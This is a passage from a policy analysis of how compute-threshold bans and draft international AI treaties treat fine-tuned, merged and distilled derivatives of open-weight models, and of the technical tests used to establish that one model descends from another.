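The second row is probably the most instructive for a release ban, because it separates two questions that the other rows combine: whether a model is too large to publish, and whether a particular person contributed enough to be responsible for it. A cumulative count suits the question of size but can't settle who is responsible. An incremental count helps only with responsibility, because a publisher's share of the work doesn't show how large the model is.

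### A chain of small modifications

Suppose now that four publishers, instead of one, add B's 2e23 FLOP. The first downloads A's model, adds 5e22 FLOP and uploads the result. Each of the other three does the same with the previous publisher's model.

| Publisher | Total behind the model (FLOP) | Own run as a share of the model downloaded | All additions so far as a share of A's model |
|---|---|---|---|
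| First | 8.9e23 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Second | 9.4e23 | 5.6% | 11.9% |
| Third | 9.9e23 | 5.3% | 17.9% |
| Fourth | 1.04e24 | 5.1% | 23.8% |
| Fifth | 1.09e24 | 4.8% | 29.8% |
| Sixth | 1.14e24 | 4.6% | 35.7% |

Under a full cumulative count, the fourth publisher crosses the 1e24 line even though it did the same amount of training as each of the first three. The fifth and sixth are also over the line, because they republish modified versions of a forbidden model.

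SB 53 may not reach even the fourth publisher. Its compute clause counts the original training run and the modifications that "the developer" applies. For the fourth publisher, those are A's run of 8.4e23 and its own modification of 5e22. The three runs in between are neither the original run nor the fourth publisher's work. Read literally, the clause gives every publisher in the chain a total of 8.9e23, so none crosses the threshold. A court could avoid this by treating everything behind the downloaded model as its original training, but the text doesn't require that. The FRONTIER Act's clause has the same wording, and therefore the same gap. A drafter who had only A and B in mind would be unlikely to notice it.

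Under the EU's one-third test, none of the six publishers becomes a provider if they know the compute figures, because each adds only 4.6 to 6 per cent. The share falls along the chain because each publisher starts from a model trained with more compute than the one before. The Commission's test compares one modifier's compute with that of the model it modified, so the sixth publisher's share excludes the other five runs. If "the original model" always meant A's, and all later additions counted together, the sixth publisher would pass a third with a run of 5e22.

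The result is the opposite if publishers can't learn or estimate the compute of the model they downloaded. Each run of 5e22 exceeds the fallback threshold of 3.3e22, so every such publisher becomes a provider. The table below shows the first publisher in the chain that each approach covers.

| What counts | First publisher caught |
|---|---|
| Every run by anyone | Fourth |
| A's original run plus the publisher's own, as in a literal reading of SB 53 | None |
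| The publisher's own run against 1e24 | None |
| The publisher's own run against a third of the model it downloaded | None |
| The publisher's own run against the EU fallback figure | First, and each one after it |
| All additions since A's release against a third of A's compute | Sixth |

A longer chain with larger steps shows how far an incremental count can drift. If each publisher adds 30 per cent to the model it downloads, the total grows by a factor of 1.3 each time. After ten publishers, it is

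8.4 × 10²³ × 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

nearly 14 times A's training and above the AI Act's level for systemic risk. Nobody has passed the one-third mark. The tenth publisher's run alone takes about 2.7e24 FLOP, more than three times what A spent. Ten independent publishers are unlikely to line up this neatly, but a single company could divide one large project among several subsidiaries. An incremental rule therefore needs a provision that treats related publishers as one, along with some way of noticing that they are related.

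A full cumulative count has the opposite fault, because it can put all the responsibility on a trivial change. The third publisher's model has used 9.9e23 FLOP, which is 1e22 below the line. Someone who trains it on 100 billion tokens adds 1.2e22 and breaks the ban, while someone who trains A's original model on the same data stays far below the line. Training the third publisher's model on 80 billion tokens would add only 9.6e21 and remain lawful, with about 4e20 FLOP to spare. The difference between these runs is a poor guide to danger. Any sharp line creates such cases, but in a chain of modified models the person who crosses the line may not have known how close it was.

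The fourth publisher can calculate its position only with accurate figures from A and the three publishers in between. A small error can make a forbidden model appear lawful. Suppose A's model page lists 6.5 trillion training tokens instead of 7 trillion. A's compute then appears to be 7.8e23 FLOP and the fourth publisher's total 9.8e23, which is lawful, but the true total is 1.04e24. If A's figure is correct but one of the intermediate publishers leaves out its own run of 5e22, the total appears to be 9.9e23. In either case, the fourth publisher would upload a forbidden model in good faith.

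The two counts also give publishers opposite incentives. Under the EU's test, publishers benefit from knowing the base model's compute, because the fallback treats them more strictly. A cumulative count with no fallback gives a good excuse to publishers who know nothing about the base model, which puts those who keep careful records at a disadvantage. A cumulative ban therefore needs its own rule for missing figures. It could require publishers to estimate the base model's compute from its size and any published token count, and to add no more than a small fixed amount when no estimate is possible. That would protect ordinary hobbyists and still prevent a company from adding 2e23 FLOP to a model of unknown origin. However, the publisher would have to name the base model correctly, and a regulator would need a way to check.

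## What draft treaties say about modifying released models

With a fixed limit on each modification, B would not need to find out how much compute the base model took. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach. One version is on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, and its definition of a training run covers some merges. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains an annotated version.

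Under one draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. Each member state would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training runs above 1e23 FLOP. Runs above 1e22 FLOP would need advance approval, while smaller runs would not have to be reported. Post-training includes any run after a model's pretraining and any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect.

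### Why the draft caps modification

Scher and colleagues intend the lower cap mainly for models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 1e24 FLOP, including open ones such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4e24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5e24). Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using weights that are already online, but can prevent large modifications. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which are much easier to find than copies of a file.

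The wording is broader than this reason requires. Post-training includes any run after pretraining, so the cap would also protect a model that A trained and released after the agreement began.

A release ban prohibits B from uploading the derivative, while MIRI's draft prohibits B from training it, even if B never shares it. The cap would therefore apply to a company like Cursor, which modified an open model on a huge scale but kept the weights private. It would also apply to someone who trained an adapter and uploaded only that file, so nobody would have to decide whether an adapter is a complete model.

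The draft requires each state to prevent forbidden runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. In practice, responsibility falls on the person doing the training and on the state where the chips are. A needs approval for its original run but has no duties over what strangers later do with the weights, and Platform C has no duties at all.

B's run of 2e23 FLOP would be illegal under MIRI's draft because it is twice the post-training cap, but it falls below Europe's one-third threshold. MIRI's cap doesn't grow with the base model. It equals 12 per cent of the compute used to train A's model but only 2 per cent of that used to train gpt-oss-120B, so the largest public models can be modified the least relative to their training compute.

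For small models, the cap can be stricter than it needs to be. Suppose B takes an old model trained with 1e22 FLOP and trains it for another 2e23. That run is illegal, although B could seek approval to train a new model from scratch with the same total compute. B therefore has a reason to claim that it is pretraining a new model, for which the limit is ten times higher. Inspectors who read the training code would probably notice that it loads existing weights, but they would only read it if B had declared the run.

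### Which runs the thresholds would catch

The table applies the draft to training runs from earlier sections. The figure for Xiaomi's reinforcement learning is an estimate.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training A's model on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's text | 1.2e21 | No report |
| Xiaomi's supervised training of Qwen3.5-9B | 4.2e21 | No report |
| The same data used to train A's model | 9.3e21 | No report |
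| Reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's largest model | about 3e22 | Approval needed |
| One publisher's step in the chain of small modifications | 5e22 | Approval needed |
| B's fine-tuning | 2e23 | Banned |
| Continued training of the larger *Thomson* model | 4.6e23 | Banned |
| A's original training | 8.4e23 | Approval needed |

The cap would stop projects that substantially rebuild a model, but it would miss improvements in one dangerous field that take little compute. The supervised training that made Xiaomi's small model much better at cybersecurity used less than half the compute that would trigger reporting. Most distillation and merging also falls below the reporting threshold.

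Scher and colleagues are fairly comfortable with unmonitored runs because models trained with about 1e22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. But that evidence comes from models trained with only that much compute in total. It doesn't cover adding 1e22 FLOP to an open model already trained with 5e24, because the fine-tuner starts with all the base model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues also warn that a major innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning compute would put the agreement at risk, and they would restrict research into better training methods partly for this reason.

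The draft treaties limit compute as a substitute for limiting capabilities directly, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. This is a good reason for a rule on pretraining but a weaker one for a rule on modifications, since a regulator can test the base model first and has some idea of what a fine-tuner is adding.

A fixed cap also forbids large but harmless training runs, such as one that teaches A's model Icelandic. The treaty's technical body could exempt activities it considered safe (the draft's examples are medical technology and self-driving cars), but the publisher would have to request the exemption.

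### Dividing one run into many

Every limit in the draft applies to a single training run. The draft has no clause for adding up successive runs on the same model, whether one person or several carry them out.

In the chain of small modifications, each publisher's run uses 5e22 FLOP, which is within the post-training cap. Each run needs approval, and an inspector could refuse the fourth because of the first three, but the draft doesn't require the inspector to count earlier runs. A developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's compute. The technical body may ask for more documents, which could include the base model's history.

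B could also avoid the approval stage by splitting up the training. Training software routinely saves a model partway through and resumes later, so B could divide 2e23 FLOP into 21 runs of about 9.5e21 each, all below the reporting level. The result would be nearly the same as that of one long run.

The hardware for this is within reach of a small organisation. Members would have to declare and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that exactly 16 of them, running at half their theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers, reach 1e22 FLOP in 7.3 days. At the same rate:

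| Compute added (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|
| 1e22, the reporting level | 7.3 days |
| 5e22, one publisher in the chain | 37 days |
| 1e23, the post-training cap | 73 days |
| 2e23, B's fine-tuning | 146 days |
| 1e24, the cap on all training | 2 years |

Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. MIRI chose this size partly because it makes a forbidden pretraining run impractically slow. The run would take two years, which is probably long enough to put most people off. But the cap on post-training is ten times lower, so an undeclared cluster can reach it in less than two and a half months.

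A government might reply that B's 21 runs were a single run, because the draft's definition of a training run includes methods that proceed in stages, such as training on a planned sequence of tasks. A court could treat 21 weekly runs by one person, on one model and with one plan, as a single process. That argument would be much weaker for runs by separate publishers who had never met.

### What else the cap relies on

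Several other clauses would make evasion harder, although none fits B's case well.

The draft bars owners of small clusters from connecting them into a larger one, rotating chips between sites to defeat monitoring, or using them for prohibited training. B does none of these things if each short run is lawful by itself. The draft also restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Splitting a run into pieces might count as such a method, but the article is about research, and B has not discovered anything.

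The draft protects whistleblowers who report evasion and obliges members to offer them asylum. This could work well against a company with a hundred employees, but B may be working alone, with no colleagues who could report the evasion.

States can also request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the United States and China must both agree, and a country may face no more than 20 of these inspections a year. Governments would presumably reserve them for suspected secret data centres. Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips to take about two years, and they acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips are quite difficult to find.

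The approval rule is much stronger for declared runs. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. The website version is more lenient because *Article IV* lets a developer start if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time.

A drafter could close much of the gap by applying the cap to the total post-training that one person, or several people acting together, carried out on the same model within a year. That would cover B's 21 runs. To cover successive modifications by unconnected people, the rule would have to count every modification since the original release, and each publisher would again depend on other people's records. The per-run cap is easy for B to apply because it doesn't require those records.

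### No rule on publishing the result

The draft contains no clause on publishing weights. Article I forbids members to deploy superintelligence, but B's model isn't superintelligent. Article VIII forbids them to share banned research, including by publishing or hosting it. A state could argue that a model made with a banned method reveals that method, but the article describes research into algorithms and chips, and a weights file is usually a product of research rather than research itself.

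The withdrawal clause is worded more broadly, but it applies only to a departing state, which must help show that it will be unable to train or deploy systems above the thresholds. Scher and colleagues also suggest that, before any treaty exists, the United States and China develop standards for open weights related to chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Suppose B secretly trains A's model with another 2e23 FLOP and uploads the result to C. The draft makes B's training illegal, but it allows C to keep hosting the file and anyone to download and run it. Although the draft includes many ways to find chips, it includes no way to remove a model.

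The stated reason for not controlling use is convincing for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It is less convincing for a file that B uploaded an hour ago, because C could still remove it before many people have copies. A release ban and a cap on modification would therefore work better together. The cap can stop a large training run before there is anything to publish, and the ban still applies to a model whose training nobody noticed.

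### The 2023 compute cap

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), applies its rule to finished systems. It would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 1e24 FLOP. The treaty doesn't mention open weights, but it would ban their release above that threshold, because publishing a model transfers it to anyone who downloads it.

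The same list covers almost everyone in the running example. B develops and transfers the model, C possesses a copy and transfers it to others, and anyone who downloads the model possesses it and may use it. Only A is clearly outside it, because its own model took only 8.4e23 FLOP.

All this assumes that B's model is above the threshold, but the treaty doesn't mention fine-tuning, merging or derivatives. It sets the threshold by the compute "required to develop" a system. The most natural reading counts both A's training and B's, a total of 1.04e24 FLOP, because B's model needed both. B could reply that it used only 2e23 FLOP to develop the new system and found the original model online. The ban's focus on systems counts against this reply, but one more sentence in the treaty would have settled the question.

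The treaty also doesn't specify whether a student model's training compute includes its teacher's. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no conversion for lower precision, although developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

The treaty also sets a second threshold at 1e21 FLOP, above which anyone who develops or uses a system must follow safety rules. Xiaomi's derivative of Qwen3.5-9B would exceed this threshold with its 4.2e21 FLOP of supervised training alone. Miotti's treaty would therefore regulate this cyber model, which MIRI's draft lets anyone train without a report. But the threshold is so low that it would also cover ordinary users of many small models.

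A ban on possession would be very hard to enforce. The treaty makes no exception for existing copies, so anyone in a member state who had DeepSeek-R1 on a hard drive would have to delete it, and police can't find those copies as easily as they can find a data centre. The treaty also requires emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading, but its example is withdrawing access to a model on the developer's servers, which doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

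### A conditional treaty and the advocacy plans

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would allow development above a compute threshold if the model passed audits. Government AI safety institutes would examine the model periodically during development and could have the work paused if they found an unacceptable risk. The proposed treaty includes no ban on releasing weights and no clause on derivatives.

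The institutes would also decide how to count compute. In a footnote, Scholefield and colleagues note a disagreement over whether to count post-training as well as pretraining. B would need an audit if post-training counted, but if only pretraining counted, no amount of fine-tuning would take B's model over a 1e24 threshold. Leaving this to specialists makes the rule easier to update, but publishers couldn't know what it required of them until the institutes had decided.

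In their discussion of security, they want developers to protect weights because a thief could fine-tune them to remove the safeguards. A developer who publishes the weights lets anyone do the same, but the treaty doesn't address that case.

The other proposals they review set widely different thresholds. Trager and colleagues suggest regulating models above 1e24 FLOP and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 1e25, while Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would prohibit development outright only above 2.5e25. B's model, at 1.04e24 FLOP, is just over the lowest threshold and far below the other two.

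The review also covers *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the plan seems more favorable than others to thresholds based on the amount and quality of training data. Such thresholds could reflect short, targeted fine-tuning better than a compute total does, but there is no standard way to measure data quality.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan that the company Gladstone AI prepared for the US State Department, gives liability more prominence. Its executive summary recommends an agency to license AI development, along with criminal and civil liability at every level of the AI supply chain. It names open-access models as especially prone to proliferation. A, B and C could all be liable at once under this plan, but the summary doesn't specify how to divide liability among them or how to treat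 a modified model.

The plan's main unit of measurement also fits derivatives badly. Harris and colleagues would set limits according to "breakout time", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch to match the best existing one. Their example aims for 18 months. A person who starts from published weights doesn't train from scratch, so the real time could be far shorter. A regulator would have to recalculate the figure whenever a strong open model came out to keep it realistic.

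Five months after Gladstone delivered its plan, another part of the US government, the NTIA, recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting those then available (*FACT SHEET*, 2024). The agency valued open weights because developers can build on and adapt them. Özcan and colleagues also reject a simple choice between open and closed models.

### When A, B and C are in different states

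A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a derivative can easily involve three countries. The outcome depends heavily on which of them has not joined.

Suppose B's state hasn't joined the agreement. B fine-tunes A's model with 2e23 FLOP on its own chips and uploads it to C, which is in a member state. Under MIRI's draft, nobody in a member state has broken a rule, because A's release was lawful, B isn't under a member's jurisdiction, and C may host any model. Members don't have to enforce the agreement against non-members, as MIRI explains, but they must help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against the development of superintelligence in non-member states.

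The draft relies mainly on hardware to control outsiders. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states that hadn't joined. B could still rent chips in a member state over the internet, but the technical body would monitor those chips and could detect a run above the cap. Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as a stricter option. These measures would not stop B from using 16 chips it already owns.

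The draft presumes that unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. Read literally, that presumption covers B's fine-tuning run. The draft lets members respond to efforts to build superintelligence with sanctions and, if those fail, with sabotage or military force, including against states that haven't joined. Any response must be necessary and proportionate, so nobody could justify an air strike over a modified 20-billion-parameter model. But the draft offers no milder step designed for a case like this, such as requiring C to remove the file.

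If A's state is the one outside the treaty, MIRI's draft leaves a different gap, because it doesn't forbid anyone to possess or modify a model trained above the limits elsewhere. A could train a model with 5e24 FLOP, five times the limit for members, and publish it. B, in a member state, could download the model and, with approval, train it with another 5e22 FLOP. The inspectors could refuse permission, but B wouldn't need it for a run below 1e22 FLOP.

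If only C's state is outside the treaty, B's government has to stop the forbidden run. If it fails and B uploads the model, it can punish B, but the file stays on a server that no member state controls.

The next table compares the two treaties that set fixed limits, assuming that the compute cap from 2023 counts A's and B's training together.

| State outside the treaty | MIRI's draft | The 2023 compute cap |
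|---|---|---|
| A's | B may not add more than 1e23 FLOP in one run, but may build on a model above the limit | B may not possess or modify a model above the limit, and C may not host it |
| B's | C may host the derivative, and other states can only restrict chips or put pressure on B's state | C may not host the derivative, and people in member states may not download it |
| C's | B's run is illegal, but the file can stay online | B may not upload the derivative and people in member states may not download it, but C can keep it online |

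In theory, the 2023 treaty does better in all three cases because it applies to the file itself, which can enter a member state even when its maker is outside that state's jurisdiction. The state could make a large platform remove the derivative without knowing who trained it, but it could do much less about private downloads from C if C were abroad.

Even among members, someone has to decide which state is responsible, since B might live in one country and rent chips in another. MIRI's draft handles this well for banned research by requiring each state involved to prevent its own part. Its notes give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The article on training has no such provision and refers only to an entity "within its jurisdiction". A drafter should apply the research rule to training too, so that neither B's country nor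 the one with the chips can leave enforcement to the other.

Trade pressure would be another way to influence a state that hasn't joined. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and colleagues in which states that meet international standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that don't. The restrictions would have to expressly cover free downloads of open weights, because B charges nothing for the derivative and the file doesn't go through customs.

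## Showing that one model descends from another

A publisher can name the wrong base model by mistake, leave the name out, or claim to have trained the whole model from scratch. Any of these can hide compute that a cumulative count should include. If B uploads its fine-tuned version of A's model as its own work and declares 2e23 FLOP, the figure is plausible for a model with 20 billion parameters and the release looks lawful. A's 8.4e23 FLOP is added to the total only if someone proves that B's model descends from A's.

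Assigning liability along a chain requires even more proof. In the chain of small modifications, the fourth publisher's total depends on three earlier runs, so a regulator has to identify every link to know who crossed the threshold. Under a capability ban, a regulator needs to establish lineage only to decide whether anyone besides the publisher is responsible.

### What model pages declare

Hugging Face has an optional field for naming a model's base model, but nobody checks what publishers enter. Of 1,922,385 models on the platform, 29.6 per cent had a base-model tag and 7.1 per cent named their training datasets, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Some of the models without a base-model tag are original models with no parent to name. The free-text descriptions fill few of the gaps. About a third of models have no description, and the median description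 is 238 words long, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 per cent had at least one important field missing or wrong.

When publishers name a parent, they are usually right. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compared the weights of 101 models with those of their listed parents and found two with no detectable relation. For some others, a different model was a closer match. For example, eight models listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent but were almost identical to the version Alibaba released without post-training. That kind of mistake would barely change a compute count. But these publishers had no release ban to avoid, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how honest people would be under one. Even a correct tag doesn't include the parent's FLOP.

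### Comparing weights

Weight tests, like merging, work because a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of its base. Separately trained models start from different random numbers, so their weights are unrelated even if they learned from the same data.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small groups of weights whose order is set by chance when the model is randomly initialized. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, while in unrelated models the pairs come out in random order. The strength of the pattern gives a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well.

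Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It detected all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the related models had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its Llama 2 base, or 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's own training. That exceeds Europe's one-third threshold, but Cursor added eight times that share to make Composer 2.

The p-values are exact only if the two models have the same architecture and nobody has rearranged the weights to disguise them. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, which has no such guarantee but showed no sign of excess false alarms on 141 unrelated pairs of models. The second test can also compare models layer by layer, and they used it to find which layers Meta had kept when it cut down Llama 3.1-8B to make two smaller models.

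Ritch's method, Spanner, compares models that differ in size and vocabulary. It describes each layer by its effect on tokens in both vocabularies, then measures the angle between the two sets of layers. The angle runs from 0 for identical models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. The table shows the share of related pairs that Spanner and several earlier methods found when Ritch set each one to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. The figures for AWM, HuRef and REEF come from AWM's developers, who also chose the smaller set of pairs.

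| Method | What it compares | Pairs tested | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Weights | 150, of which 60 related | 100% |
| Spanner | Weights | The same 150 | 96.7% |
| HuRef | Weights | The same 150 | 86.7% |
| REEF | Internal activity on set prompts | The same 150 | 30% |
| Spanner | Weights | 6,515, of which 83 parent and child | 94.0% |
| PhyloLM | Outputs | The same 6,515 | 61.5% |

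The larger set is the better guide, because 90 unrelated pairs are too few to measure a 1 per cent error rate. One of Spanner's two misses in the smaller set may also be a mistake in the answer key, which lists a parent for one model that the model's own page contradicts.

These tests take little time or money. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with each other took Spanner about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting downloads. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and returns a result in about two minutes. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its main test and falsely matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. It returns no firm result when the evidence is weak, because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative. But it missed a model whose developer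 had extended the base from 32 layers to 48.

### Heavy training, merges and chains

Weight comparison gets harder as training gets longer. Spanner's median distance between a base model and an ordinary fine-tuned version was 0.14. After continued pretraining it was 1.44, close to the 1.57 between unrelated models. A derivative on the scale of Composer 2 might therefore look unrelated to its base under Spanner, although Zhu and colleagues' test may still work after longer training. Such derivatives also add the most compute, so lineage evidence matters most for enforcing a compute ban in cases where some of the tests are weakest.

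Merges are easier to trace to their parents. Spanner's median distance from a merge to a parent was only 0.15. Bin Adil and Aamir could also estimate each parent's share by calculating which mix of the candidate parents best reproduced the merged weights. For one merge of three models, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the calculation gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. A regulator could use this method to apply a rule that ignores parents below a minimum share.

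The method works only if the regulator's candidates include the model's true parent. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a true parent, the calculation gave a grandparent a share of 0.44. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, a test that looks for every ancestor instead of the single best match, with a chosen level of confidence. Its benchmark covers 455 models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports matching all 76 derivatives it tested to the right one of six model families, with the narrowest margin for merges. But choosing among known families is easier than recognising that a model belongs to none of them.

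Working out the order in which models descend from one another is harder than showing that they are related. In 52 known chains of three models, Spanner placed the middle model correctly between the other two 81 per cent of the time. It can't identify which end came first, although upload dates will often show this. Two models can also be related because both descend from a third. If B and a stranger each fine-tune A's model, a weight test will link their models even though neither used the other's work.

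### Marks and records that the developer holds

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before releasing a model. In some methods, the developer trains the model to give a fixed, secret answer to a secret prompt, then gives the same prompt to a suspected derivative. *KinGuard* (2026) describes a less conspicuous version, tested on three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The developer trains the model repeatedly on a special set of texts. An examiner then gives a suspected derivative the first half of each text and measures whether it handles the second half better than it handles comparable texts it was never trained on.

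Another method requires no planted signal, only a record of A's training examples and their order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the tendency of models to remember recent training examples better than early ones. The examiner measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each example and checks whether the probabilities rise with A's training order. If A's training data was shuffled, an unrelated model should not assign higher probabilities to the examples A used last. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was at most about one in a hundred million in all but six cases.

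Both approaches depend on A. A must plant the mark before release, and the training-order test needs A's training data in its original order, which few companies publish. If a ban held A responsible for its descendants, A would have little reason to help. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) reports that long further training can erase planted marks. Merging may also weaken them, because the merged model takes only part of its weights from the marked one. If nobody gave the teacher the secret prompt, a student model is unlikely to learn the secret answer.

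### Comparing outputs alone

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can still look for signs that it descends from another. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models thousands of short random prompts and counted how often two models chose the same next token. If a suspected derivative agreed with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any of a set of control models, they counted it as a derivative.

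The test was run on two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, none above 4 billion parameters. It found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of its matches were correct. With more prompts, it found more derivatives but also made more false matches, because it began to pick up resemblances between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls, chosen at random, fewer than 10 per cent of matches on the more varied benchmark were correct.

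Comparing outputs can mislead because unrelated models can behave alike. Zhu and colleagues found that two separately trained models produced outputs closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did, even though Meta made CodeLlama from Llama 2. Heavy fine-tuning makes descent harder to detect. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), which covers image generators, reports that its output test usually traced lightly modified models to their base but rarely did so after heavy training on a new style. In that test, merged models fell between their parents.

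A regulator enforcing a release ban seldom has to rely on outputs. The banned act is publishing weights, so the regulator can download both B's upload and A's model and run the stronger tests on the weights. Outputs matter mainly when the suspected parent is a closed model whose owner won't share its weights, or when the publisher used distillation.

### Tracing a teacher

Weight tests can connect a student model to the base its developer started from but not to its teacher. For the distilled models Ritch examined, the median distance from student to base was 0.48. The distance from student to teacher was 1.57, the same as for unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues define a student and its teacher as independent in their test.

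Simply comparing outputs doesn't solve the problem. Ritch tested seven cases with PhyloLM, which compares models' answers to set prompts. The students were typically no closer to their teachers than the base models had been before distillation. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) also found that neither the similarity of answers nor the probability each candidate teacher assigns to the student's text was enough to identify the teacher reliably.

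Newer methods look for what distillation changed in the student model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that compares the student with its own base model, and tests it on models including DeepSeek's six R1 students. The examiner has to know the base model and include the real teacher among the candidates. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), which tests image models, describes scoring every candidate teacher and selecting the best fit. This approach always selects a candidate, even if the real teacher isn't on the list. Accuracy is also difficult to measure because many leading models may already have learned from each other's text.

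Companies and governments have therefore relied on other evidence, such as account records, which outsiders can't easily check. In July 2026, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's leading model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier*, 2026). The same day, Shen reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Account records can show that a customer collected millions of answers, but connecting those answers to a particular published model takes the customer's training records or a witness.

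### Two public disputes

In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues, writing as a group called HonestAGI, alleged that Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They measured the spread of the weights in four matrices of each layer and plotted it from the first layer to the last. The curves for the two models had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also showed that a model Alibaba had openly converted in the same way kept curves similar to its parent's.

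Huawei denied the allegation, and someone took the analysis offline. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the calculation. The evidence was a good reason to investigate, but it was not proof. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. A curve with one point per layer also holds far less information than a match between thousands of hidden units.

The second dispute shows how a high similarity score can mislead. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Upstage was competing in a government project that required models trained from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko pointed to a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals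 inside each layer.

Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same general direction. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close to one another in value, so nearly any two lists of them score high. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before computing the similarity gives the ordinary correlation, which is −1 for these two lists.

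Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later redid the analysis this way, and the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. In the same analysis, a model known to derive from GLM scored 1.0 and an unrelated Microsoft model scored 0.02.

On January 2, before the new figures came out, Upstage showed its training logs and saved checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. It also pointed out that the disputed weights were about 0.0004 per cent of the model and that only 41 per cent of Solar's vocabulary overlapped with GLM's, as Digital Today reported. Ko apologised the next day. Sionic AI concluded in its own reanalysis that LayerNorm weights can't prove or disprove descent, so the training records were the more important part of Upstage's defence.

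### What a 1 per cent error rate does to 100,000 uploads

Suppose a regulator or a platform screens 100,000 uploads for undeclared descent from A's model, using a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated models. If 200 of the uploads are undeclared descendants and the test detects 94 per cent of them, it will correctly flag 188 models and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about one flag in six will be correct.

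| False-positive rate | Descendants flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 188 | 998 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 188 | 100 | 65% |
| 0.01% | 188 | 10 | 95% |

The table overstates how well a stricter test would perform, because such a test would normally miss more real descendants. Nikolić and colleagues report that 90 to 95 per cent of matches were correct, but that rate wouldn't hold here. True matches would be far less common than in their larger benchmark, where 383 of 531 models were derivatives.

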